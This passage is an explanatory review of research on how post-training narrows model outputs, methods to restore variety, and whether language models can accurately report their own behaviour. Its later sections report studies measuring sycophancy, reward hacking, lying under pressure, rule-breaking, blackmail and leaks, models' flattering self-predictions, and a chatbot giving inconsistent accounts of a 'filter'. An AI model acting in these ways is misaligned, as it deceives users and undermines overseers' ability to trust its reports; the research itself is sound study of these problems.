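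A higher temperature also makes nonsense more likely. Suppose that besides the two sensible answers there are 100,000 unsuitable tokens, each 20 points behind the favourite. At a temperature of 1, their combined probability is about 0.02%. At 2, it is about 82%, while the second sensible answer still has a probability of only about 0.02%. The program would start picking nonsense long before it regularly picked the other sensible answer. This would explain why text-davinci-002 went from repetitive to incoherent with little in between. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw quality fall sharply when they changed the temperature to get more varied descriptions of invented people.

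On the opinion questions, raising the temperature to 1.5 cut the error by only 0.015, while randomly varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal description cut it by 0.112. The model gives nearly the same answer every time for any one version of the prompt, but that answer can differ between versions. Some of the reduction in error could come from the added noise, but the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to those in the real surveys.

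### Steering a model towards another view

A tuned model that favours one opinion may still argue for another when a user asks. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish a model's default answer from its steerability. The default is the answer it gives when the prompt specifies no point of view, and steerability is how well it follows an instruction to take a particular one. A narrow default matters less if users can override it. For example, a chatbot might reasonably suggest a recipe with meat by default, as long as it stops when someone says they're vegan.

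Researchers trained copies of models on everyday questions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each copy learned to prefer one side of a single value, such as structure over flexibility. The researchers then tested each copy on new questions, with and without a principle in the prompt telling it which side to take. They counted a question as steerable only if the model took each side when told to.

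Llama 3.1 was steerable on 88% of questions before training, 27% after 48 steps of SFT, and 0.9% by the end. By then the model chose the side it had been trained on for almost every question, including those on topics that the training left out.

When the model answered in its own words instead of choosing between two options, the loss was much smaller. On a seven-point scale, where 7 means full agreement with the requested side and 4 is neutral, the score for answers that had to oppose the training fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The model could still argue for a view that it almost never picked when given two options.

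That result complicates the paper's explanation of the loss. Dierking and colleagues asked the models which of two options matched a given principle, and their success rate fell from 76% to 11%. They take this as a sign that the models could no longer recognise the opposing view. But a model that had learned to pick the same side in every two-option question would also fail, even if it could tell the sides apart.

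Further training on questions about which option matched a principle quickly raised steerability to 95%, while the model kept its trained default on 90% of questions. This is good evidence that the earlier training hadn't erased the opposing view. The 95% may somewhat overstate the recovery, because the new training questions closely resembled the steering test. Also, most of the retrained models gave the two answer letters a combined probability below 20%, so the test often compared two replies that the model was unlikely to write. But among usable free-form answers, steerability also rose to slightly above its original level.

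Preference tuning had similar effects. When the researchers used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, steerability stayed above 80% with β at 2 and fell below 25% with β at 0.05 (the paper reports 1/β). They also ran RLHF with raters who disagreed. With β at 0.001, a 75–25 split among raters made the model prefer the majority's answer on 93% of new questions, about the same as with unanimous raters. Even with a 55–45 split, the model preferred the majority's answer on 70% of them.

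These experiments deliberately push a model towards one side of one value, so they don't measure how steerable commercial chatbots are. But they do show that developers who test only default answers could miss a loss of steerability, and that developers may be able to repair that loss without changing the default answers.

### Favouring good answers that are rare

Other remedies change the training itself. Diverse Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO by Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps DPO's loss but changes how developers choose the pairs. For each prompt, the model writes many answers and a reward model scores them. The preferred answer is then the rarest of the high-scoring ones, and the rejected answer is the most typical of the low-scoring ones, whereas ordinary DPO would pair the best answer with the worst.

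Suppose nine good answers to the barking-dog question are sympathetic lists and one is a draft letter to the neighbour. Ordinary DPO would probably train the model towards a list, because one of the nine is likely to have the top score. The variant would train it towards the letter, if the letter's score was close enough to the top. Developers can define rarity by the model's own probability for an answer, by how often its words occur in the other answers, or by another model's judgement.

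In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent people with a first name, a birthplace and a job. Before further training, it named more than 10% of them Astrid. The best version of the new method produced up to 45.6% more variety than ordinary DPO when both kept generating new answers during training. Ordinary DPO had made the answers less varied than the starting model's, so the 30% gain over the starting model is a more cautious estimate. The test measured variety as the share of distinct names, places and jobs, which is very close to what one version of the method directly rewards.

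The main drawback is that the model must write many answers to each prompt, and each one has to be scored. In the test with invented people, the researchers also had to add pairs of valid and invalid answers to keep quality from falling.

### Setting a target for the mix of views

Dierking and colleagues change the objective instead. Their method, stance-distribution matching, adds a second penalty:

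maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the share of the model's answers that take each position, q is the mix that the developer wants, and λ (lambda) is the price of missing that target. They prove that the best mix for a single prompt is a compromise between q and the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce:

p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1 − w) · q(s)^w, where w = λ / (λ + β)

The same formula works for kinds of answer. In the dog example with β at 0.1, ordinary RLHF leads to the sympathetic list 99.98% of the time. If a developer aims for an even split between lists and plain answers, setting λ to 0.1 as well reduces the share of lists only to 98.7%, while setting it to 1 reduces the share to 69%. The new penalty has to be much stronger than the old one to make a visible difference. Within each kind, answers keep the relative probabilities that ordinary RLHF would give them,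 so the lists could all still be nearly identical.

In a preliminary trial, researchers rewarded a Llama model for favouring competition and achievement while setting a target mix of views on hierarchy. The probability that it chose the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, and the divergence between its views on hierarchy and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. But another language model had to judge which position each sampled answer took throughout training, and somebody has to decide the right mix. The researchers also pooled answers to different questions to reduce the number of samples needed, so a model could meet the target by taking one side on half the questions and the opposite side on the rest.

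### Adding notes to the training text

Springer and colleagues try to prevent the loss by starting before post-training. During pretraining, they put a short annotation before each document, with its topic, domain, main action and the people or things it mentions. The model learns to write an annotation and then a text that fits it. Post-training examples also have annotations, but the loss covers only the words of the answer:

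loss = −Σ log π(y_t | x, z, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

In this formula, x is the prompt, z is the annotation and y_t is the answer's token at position t. The examples train the model to write a good answer for a given annotation, but not to prefer the annotations that are common in the post-training data. The finished model writes an annotation before it answers, and the variety of the annotations carries over to the answers.

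On story prompts, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety between an ordinary SFT model and the base model. The method takes a lot of work, because developers must annotate the pretraining text, and they can't apply it in full to a model they have already pretrained. The annotations may also lose variety, since the same weights produce both the annotations and the answers. The method targets SFT, and later training against a reward for the whole output could narrow the annotations as well.

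### Correcting the reward for length and format

If a reward model favours long answers, a developer can subtract points for length. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared this with a more selective correction. They looked for neurons, the small units inside a network, whose activity closely tracked length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt. These made up less than 2% of all neurons. They held each one at its median activity, so the neurons couldn't affect the difference between two answers' scores.

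The next table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after DPO on pairs ranked by a 2-billion-parameter reward model. The length penalty subtracted one point per 1,000 characters.

| Reward model | Average length, characters | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2,193 | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| With length penalty | 1,571 | 40.2% | 44.5% |
| With neurons fixed | 2,201 | 50.1% | 41.9% |

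The win rates are against answers from GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. The penalty made answers 28% shorter but lowered the raw win rate. The adjusted win rate rose, so the drop may partly reflect the judge's bias toward long answers. Fixing the neurons raised both win rates but left the answers as long as before.

It also barely reduced the length bias in a second reward model, FsfairX. When the better of two answers was the shorter one, FsfairX chose correctly 77.9% of the time before the correction and 78.0% afterwards, compared to 85.1% with the length penalty. Both reward models also became slightly less accurate when the better answer had fewer paragraphs.

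Shinoda and colleagues measured quality and bias but not variety. A corrected reward may stop favouring long lists, but with a low β the model could still settle on one short answer that scores slightly above the others.

### Answers that are too varied

More variety doesn't always bring a model's answers closer to what people would write. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with people by the probability that two answers to the same question match. Suppose people divide 50–30–20 among three options, so two random people agree 38% of the time. If a model's answers divide 90–5–5, two of them match 81.5% of the time. That is about 2.1 times the human rate, so the model is too uniform. A model that picks each option equally often has a ratio of 0.88 and is too varied.

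On three large social surveys, three of the four small models in the study had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 before fine-tuning. On programming problems, the researchers measured how similar two programs were. The models' ratios there ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied solutions than people did. Fine-tuning on people's answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it, and brought them close to 1 on the surveys.

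Springer and colleagues found that variety kept falling as they added SFT examples. This needn't contradict the result, because the effect of SFT depends on how varied the examples are. The paper on over-dispersion proves that the difference between the model's and people's matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of KL(people ‖ model). A model that closely predicts people's answers must therefore have about the right amount of variety.

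A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that a model's answers match people's. In the example, a model that divided its answers 20–30–50 would have a ratio of 1 but swap the most and least popular opinions. The remedy also requires enough real answers from the people whose variety the model should match. That is feasible for a survey, but it's less clear whose answers should set the target for a coffee joke.

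### When sameness is useful

If a question has one correct answer, variety usually means mistakes. Suppose a model assigns one answer a 70% chance of being right and another a 30% chance, and these estimates are accurate. If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 70% of the time. If it chooses randomly according to those probabilities, it will be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The probabilities here express uncertainty about a fact, whereas for a joke they can describe several equally good options.

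Variety can help a model work out a response even when the user should see only the final answer, as in majority voting. Consistency is also useful in safety advice. Two people who ask whether to sedate a neighbour's dog should both learn that sedation could kill it, even if one gets a list and the other a paragraph.

Some chatbots let users choose a personality, so two people can get answers that sound quite different. But each personality can have its own narrow habits, as when ChatGPT's "Nerdy" setting kept mentioning goblins. Different personalities might also give the same advice. A blunt one and a sympathetic one might both tell every user with a barking dog next door to keep a log of the noise and call the council.

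The survey experiments by Jang and colleagues suggest that even giving a model many personalities may not restore the variety found among people. When GPT-4o was given the same personal description and question 50 times, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. A real person would often repeat their answer too, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But the combined answers from 100 descriptions still differed widely from the survey results, and descriptions based on the actual respondents did no better.

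## Can a model accurately describe its own behaviour?

Researchers need hundreds of sampled answers to establish that a chatbot keeps giving the same answer, or that it writes more lists than a person would. Asking the chatbot is much quicker. If it replies that it tends to write long, balanced answers with bullet points, it is probably right. But anyone who has used a few chatbots could say the same, so the reply may reflect only what people write about chatbots in general.

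### What counts as self-knowledge

A self-report is anything a model says about its own behaviour, states or training. It is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than what an outsider with the same information would say about the model. It also has to be more accurate than the model's answer to the same question about AI in general.

Suppose a model puts its advice about a barking dog in a list 90% of the time, and correctly predicts that figure. If it gives the same figure for chatbots in general, its accuracy shows only that it knows roughly how chatbots behave. We would learn more from a correct prediction of something unusual. If the model drafted a letter to the neighbour in 40% of its answers, other chatbots almost never did, and the model predicted this about itself, general knowledge of chatbots couldn't explain its accuracy.

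"Introspection" is a narrower term for a self-report that depends on the model's own internal state and that an outsider with the same information couldn't match. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) points out that GPT-4o is accurate when it says "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", but probably got this from its training data or prompt.

### Predicting a single answer

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict a property of the answer they would give to a prompt, such as its second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour the option that made more money. They avoided asking "What would you answer?", because a model could get that right just by answering the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

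At first, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, to serve as a well-informed outsider.

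Each model predicted its own answers more accurately than the other model did. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. A difference in general ability can't explain why both models did better on their own answers. Too few training examples probably can't either, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

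In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training it to predict its own answers. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. If the model had only memorised a description of its earlier behaviour, its predictions should have kept matching the old answers.

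Binder and colleagues suggest that the network simulates itself by internally computing the answer it would give, then the property of that answer it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed on long answers, which a network can't compute before it produces its first token. It would also limit the ability's practical value, because anyone who wants to know how a model would answer one prompt can give it the prompt.

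The models were no better at predicting their own sycophancy than other models trained on their behaviour. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was 76.5% accurate at predicting whether Llama would. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that even without fine-tuning, models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can. Their tasks included predicting one of the first ten words of an answer and predicting which side of an ethical dilemma the model would choose after reasoning about it. The advantage was statistically significant on average (p = 0.021) but didn't appear in every task. Self-prediction scored higher than the average of the ten named models for words (55% vs 52%) and dilemmas (69% vs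 62%), but lower for identifying which of five similar prompts had produced an answer (39% vs 43%). The ten models' scores appear to come from predicting one another, though the paper doesn't make this clear.

They also found that GPT-5.2's quick answers to dilemmas came closer to its reasoned ones when they asked it to predict its eventual choice. From experiments on a smaller model, they suggest that such a prompt spreads the network's attention more widely, so it analyses the dilemma more carefully. But careful analysis would bring quick answers closer to reasoned ones even if the model had no self-knowledge. They could check this by asking GPT-5.2 to predict another model's eventual choice and seeing whether its answers shift in the same way.

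### Naming a habit that came from training

Users are more likely to ask a model about its habits than to ask it to predict the second character of its next answer. *Tell me about yourself* (2025) provides some of the best evidence that models can describe their habits. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways without describing the behaviour to them, and the models could then describe it.

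*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. The researchers trained one model to prefer risky gambles to smaller guaranteed rewards, another to write code with security holes, and others to play a game in which the model has to get a person to say a secret word without saying it first. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

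| Habit | Full fine-tuning | Very small change to one layer | One vector added to the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Writing insecure code | 82 | 85 | 87 |
| Steering people to say "ring" | 72 | 66 | 66 |
| Steering people to say "spring" | 68 | 56 | 61 |

Each figure is the percentage of answers that correctly described the habit. For the last column, the researchers added the same list of numbers to the model's activations each time, without changing its weights. Activations are the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes text.

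These self-reports contain more than general knowledge about AI, because ordinary chatbots aren't trained to write insecure code. But an outsider who read the fine-tuning examples could easily spot the habit, so the reports don't meet the definition of introspection. They could still be useful to someone without access to the training data.

The models may not be describing themselves, though. The question "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" is itself a choice between a risky option and a safe one, so a model that leans towards risk in every choice will answer "risk". Similarly, training that makes the word "ring" more prominent could make a model pick it from a list of ten words. A single vector is enough to produce the answers, which fits this explanation. The vectors also had little effect on descriptions of other habits. A vector from the risk experiment produced the right description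 of the coding habit in at most 22% of answers, so the researchers found no sign of a general ability to describe habits.

Another result is harder to explain as a general pull towards one word. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes work by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions. The models could then report those weights accurately. A general pull wouldn't produce a different correct number for each feature.

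### Noticing an inserted concept

Researchers can also put a known concept into a model's activations and see whether the model reports it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models. To find a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector while it answered.

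To succeed, the model had to say that it detected something before mentioning the concept, then identify the concept correctly. The order matters because a model could otherwise notice that it was talking about the concept and infer the injection from its own words. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the commercially released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

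Failures were much more common than successes. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only the detection and the name of the concept. The model may have invented its claims that the thought felt intense or out of place.

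Preference tuning seems to affect a model's ability to detect injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes tests of OLMo 3.1 32B after each stage of training. The SFT version reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. The DPO version reported an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one, and almost never when there wasn't. But it both detected and correctly named the concept in only 3.5% of trials with an injection. When the researchers repeated DPO with shuffled preferences, the gap between real and false detections nearly disappeared.

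The researchers traced detection in another open model, Gemma 3 27B, to parts of the network that promote a default "no". An injection can activate other parts that suppress them. Removing a pattern of activity associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%, so the tuned model had evidently been denying many injections it could have reported. DPO also made OLMo 2 less likely to say yes when asked about its inner life. A tuned model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't detected anything.

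### What the model actually detects

A model that detects injected changes to its activations has information that a person who sees only the prompt lacks. Several critics question how much this shows about the model's ability to describe itself.

Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's experiment, "my activations have been altered" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference between an injection and a prompt. The models may therefore have detected that something was unusual without detecting its cause. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders can't alter those models' activations.

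They also require the model to represent something about its own internal state, not merely react to it. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It might be very accurate, but few people would call it introspective. Singh and colleagues accept that even a model that passed their test might work this way, so they also want evidence about its internal workings. That standard is stricter than a user needs, because an accurate alarm is useful however it works, although one that responds to anything unusual is much less useful for explaining what has gone wrong.

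Lederman and Mahowald (2026) conclude, in Singh and colleagues' summary, that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that models can tell that something has happened without being able to identify the injected concept. This fits one of Lindsey's results, in which Opus 4.1 noticed 9 of 100 random vectors but described them with words that had no obvious pattern, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports that detection and identification depend on largely separate parts of the network.

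Opus 4.1 identified some concepts correctly, since Lindsey's 20% includes only trials in which it named the right concept. But adding a vector for "bread" late in the network makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question is. The model could have answered "yes" because of a general sensitivity to disturbances, then produced the right word because the vector made it more likely.

Locating an injection may also require less self-knowledge than it seems to. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), a model read nine numbered sentences while the researchers injected a disturbance into its activations during one of them, then said which one. The base version of OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time when the disturbance was at the first layer and 37.7% when it was at the seventh, compared with 11.1% by chance. A simple classifier that read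 the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time in the first-layer test. Even when the network's weights were still random, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time. The disturbance therefore leaves a trace that is easy to detect, and a model that can report where the disturbance occurred may not be able to report much else about its own processing.

A model can pass some tests of self-knowledge without using information about its internal state. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model examples of each group and asked it to sort new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers, trained on basic features of the sentences' words with the same number of examples, did at least as well as the model, so its success isn't enough to show that it can read its own activations. When the groups no longer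 corresponded to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than it would have by always picking the larger group.

A similar study tested whether models could tell how strongly they favoured a remembered fact over false evidence in the prompt. The two models were 42% to 54% accurate, while classifiers that saw only pairs of names, such as "France" and "Rome", were 48% to 57% accurate. This comparison is less fair because the classifiers apparently learned from many more examples than the 30 the models saw.

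### Nine kinds of behaviour in twelve models

These experiments concern single answers, deliberately trained habits and artificial disturbances, but a user who asks a chatbot whether it gives in under pressure wants to know how it behaves across many situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can describe this kind of behaviour, using nine evaluations. It covered six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These last three were each tested with and without reasoning, making twelve entries in total.

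The researchers divided each evaluation into conditions, measured how often a model showed a particular behaviour in each, and asked the model to predict those rates. For sycophancy, the conditions were academic subjects, and the rate was how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user insisted on a wrong one. They scored the predictions mainly by their correlation with the measured rates.

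Suppose a model abandons 10% of its correct answers in history, 30% in law and 60% in physics, but predicts rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The correlation between the predicted and real rates is almost 1 because they rise in nearly the same proportions, even though the predictions are about 22 percentage points too low on average. A model that predicted 0% for every subject would score zero because its predictions wouldn't distinguish between the subjects.

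| Behaviour | Itself, from a description | Itself, from the test items | AI agents in general, from the test items | Other models about themselves, from the test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias in decisions | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Answering knowledge questions correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Giving up correct answers | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
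| Choosing wrong answers that earn more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| Passing an airline customer to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Overall | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The figures are average correlations. The headings show whom the question was about and what information the model had. The last column is the average of the other models' predictions of their own behaviour.

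Asking a model about itself from a description of the situation was practically useless, with a correlation of 0.04. Showing the models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24. But they did just as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general", scoring 0.28, a difference within the margin of error.

The figure of 0.35 may exaggerate how much better other models' predictions are, because averaging many predictions cancels out some of their errors. A fairer comparison is between how well a single model's predictions match its own behaviour and how well they match another model's. On average, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively. The gap should be larger if models had much special knowledge of themselves.

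Claude Sonnet 4 also predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19, when both were given the model's measured rates in other conditions. Ignoring what models said and averaging the measured behaviour of the other models worked better still, with a correlation of 0.53.

### Was there anything for the models to know?

If all models behaved alike, even perfect self-knowledge would give a model no advantage over general knowledge of how models behave. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation between conditions was specific to each model. The share was only about 4% for knowledge questions, since the same subjects are hard for most models, but up to about 97% for the airline tests.

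In both airline tests, models predicted the results better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. This may not reflect self-knowledge, because other models' answers about themselves predicted those results about as well or better. Each test also had only seven conditions, so one or two unusual results could change the correlation considerably.

After the researchers accounted for how other models behaved, self-predictions made from the exact items still had a weak correlation of 0.12 with the model's behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this correlation came from the tests of demographic bias and sycophancy. It could reflect a little self-knowledge, or the predictions may have reflected something in the test items that the other models' behaviour didn't.

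The method can also miss some kinds of self-knowledge. A model that correctly said it gave in more often than most chatbots, but didn't know in which subjects, would score zero for correlation. GPT-5.5 never misused a tool in the conditions reserved for testing, so the researchers had to leave those results out. Predicting 0% throughout would have been right, but a correlation can't measure that accuracy. In tests that involved many steps, the model also saw only the opening situation, which made its behaviour hard to predict for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

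### A flattering difference

Models consistently made more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. For the six behaviours where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower on average. When they could see the exact items, the difference was 9 points. For knowledge questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs repeating on new data.

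Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted from a description alone that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject. It predicted the same for a capable AI assistant in general, so the error here was not just a bias in its own favour. Across the evaluations, though, models predicted bad behaviour more often when the question wasn't about them. This resembles the questionnaire results described earlier, in which post-training made nearly all models accept pleasant descriptions of themselves.

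In the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for plain self-reports was only 0.02 higher for the most advanced models than for the smaller ones. The confidence interval ran from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. When reasoning improved models' predictions about themselves, it also improved their predictions about AI in general.

### Why the results differ

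The positive and negative results are compatible if a model's ability to report something depends on whether the information is present in its activations when it answers. A network that receives a prompt may already be working out the first few words of its response, so some information about them is available for a prediction. An injected concept is also present in the activations while the model answers.

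When every example in narrow fine-tuning pushes a model in one direction, the resulting habit can also affect the model's answers to questions about that habit, though not necessarily in the same way as its other answers. The model may then answer correctly either because it has learned a fact about itself or because the habit influences that answer too.

No single answer shows how often a model gives in across 23 academic subjects. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this rate exists only in how the weights respond to many different prompts. To report it, the model would need to have learned the rate as a fact, but its training data is much more likely to include statements about AI assistants in general than measurements of that particular model.

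### Which case does preference tuning resemble?

Ordinary preference tuning mostly produces tendencies of this last kind. The training data contains thousands of judgements about many features at once, and raters often prefer a feature only slightly. The effects also depend on the prompt. For example, tuning can remove anger from a summary but add sympathy to advice.

Developers also train what a model says about itself, often with different examples from those that shape its other answers. OLMo 2 learned from SFT dialogues to deny having preferences, regardless of how it later answered questions about music or dogs. In the experiments on gambling and insecure code, nobody trained the models to describe the habit, so they had no trained answer that could interfere with their self-reports, whereas a commercial chatbot may well have one.

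Preference tuning can still produce a few strong habits like those in the fine-tuning experiments, such as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in metaphors. The model might be able to report this habit. If someone had asked about it before any account of it was public, a correct answer would have been informative, because the model could not have drawn it from general knowledge of AI or from text about itself. Lists and disclaimers are less useful for such a test, because people have been writing about them for years.

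### Length, hedging and refusals

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict the length of their own answers. Even after training, most models did no better than always guessing the most common result. They also failed to predict whether a film review they wrote would be positive, negative or neutral, which is the closest any of these experiments came to asking about emotional tone, and they failed to predict the name of a story's main character. Tuned models choose the name Elias so often that always guessing it would probably score well on some of the story prompts, which would make the baseline especially hard to beat.

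The researchers didn't test hedging. They also deliberately excluded from the scores any prompt that a model refused to answer, because the answer had no second character or ethical choice to predict. Untrained models also refused about half the questions about their own hypothetical answers. Some replied that, as a language model, they couldn't predict what they would have said. A set phrase learned in training can therefore prevent a self-report.

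Blandfort and Pawar came closer to studying refusals in the airline tests, where the model could carry out a forbidden request, refuse it or pass the customer to a human. But a model that refuses to change a flight is following a written policy, which differs from beginning an answer with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

Their method would work for style too. Researchers could group ordinary prompts by topic, measure how long a model's answers are and how often it hedges or refuses, then ask it to predict those figures. For comparison, they would also need to ask it the same questions about chatbots in general and have other models predict its figures. Models with unusual habits would be the most informative, such as one that hedges about cooking but not medicine, because a general description of chatbots would not fit them.

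## What is a model's account of its own filter worth?

Users who find a chatbot bland sometimes ask it why. Someone might read the usual sympathetic list about the barking dog and reply, "That sounds filtered." The model might then apologize and say that training taught it to suppress blunt answers and that its real answer was harsher. It could say this without any information about what shaped its answer, because the user supplied the idea of a filter and people have written a great deal about RLHF online.

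### Two documented conversations

*Patterns of Conversational Inertia Across Models*, a forum post by the pseudonymous arhngl, describes an exchange with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The user, who had said they were just chatting, told the model that it sounded "very templated". It agreed, and named phrases such as "thanks for pointing that out" as ready-made social templates. Then, without being asked, it offered two ways to continue the conversation. The user wrote "template again", and the model explained that it had again offered a choice. Later it promised to stop leading the conversation, but its next reply was another structured summary.

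The model described its wording correctly, but anyone who read the conversation could have done the same. Its promise was a prediction about its own behaviour, and the prediction failed. It also attributed its style to things like a "politeness protocol", but nothing in the exchange tests that explanation.

The author then showed Google's Gemini 3 Pro a draft that named these habits. When the user objected to its unrequested advice, Gemini's reply attributed the advice to "Social Autopilot" and cited two of the draft's categories by number. Those labels must have come from the draft, not from knowledge of its own training. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also read a draft before it agreed that it was repeating the pattern, so its agreement is not the "direct validation" that the post claims.

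The other case is more elaborate. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) analyses an 86-turn Korean conversation with a commercial model, given the pseudonym "Model-Z". The model assessed the market for AI hiring companies in detail but repeatedly declined to judge its own provider, often because it had no access to internal documents. Lee calls this "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying after repeated failures they can't control.

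When Lee asked for reasons, Model-Z gave several inconsistent ones. It described an "upper filter" for words and patterns as a layer it couldn't touch. Later it said nothing forbade it to judge the provider, but it had no basis for a judgement. Then it said it couldn't confirm from the inside whether it had special guidelines. After Lee recast the provider as "company X" and the model as a fictional character, Model-Z said a "tailored safety rule" suppressed statements about the company.

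Both authors selected their conversations, and neither ran a control, such as a conversation in which the user praised the model's natural style or insisted that it had no filter. The forum post relies on excerpts from one session, and one reader complained that it wasn't clear what the author was testing. Lee chose a conversation that contained the pattern and pressed the model to explain its contradictions. Judging a provider's conduct is also a different task from assessing a market, so it would be fairer to ask the same question about the provider and a competitor in separate conversations. Lee makes no claim about the model's internal workings, and neither case can show whether a model's account of its filter is true.

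### Four explanations for the same confession

When a model says it has a filter, there are at least four possible explanations. It may have real access, meaning that the filter itself affects what the model says about it. It may be repeating public writing about RLHF. It may be agreeing with the user, as tuned models often do. Or it may be playing a role that the prompt suggests, such as a machine that can finally speak freely. These explanations can also combine, since a user's premise may prompt the model to repeat that public writing.

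| Explanations | Test | Result that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Access or recall | Add and remove a filter that nobody has written about | With access, the account changes with the filter. With recall, it stays the same. |
| Access or agreement | Have the user blame a filter that the tester has removed | With access, the model corrects the user. With agreement, it confirms the filter. |
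| Access or role-play | Keep the filter and change the character the model is playing | With access, the account stays the same. With role-play, it changes. |
| Recall or agreement | Have the user suggest a cause found in no public writing, such as translation from Finnish | With recall, the model rejects the cause. With agreement, it accepts it. |
| Recall or role-play | Ask for a factual article about chatbots, then a machine's secret diary | With recall, both give the same causes. With role-play, the diary adds hidden drafts and motives. |
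| Agreement or role-play | Ask the model to play a rebellious machine while the user insists that no filter exists | With agreement, it drops the confession. With role-play, it keeps it. |

The first two tests require control over the filter. Anyone can run the last three, but the third test requires knowing that the filter hasn't changed. The tester must also keep the visible conversation the same, because if the filter changes earlier replies, a model could infer from them that the filter exists, as an outsider could.

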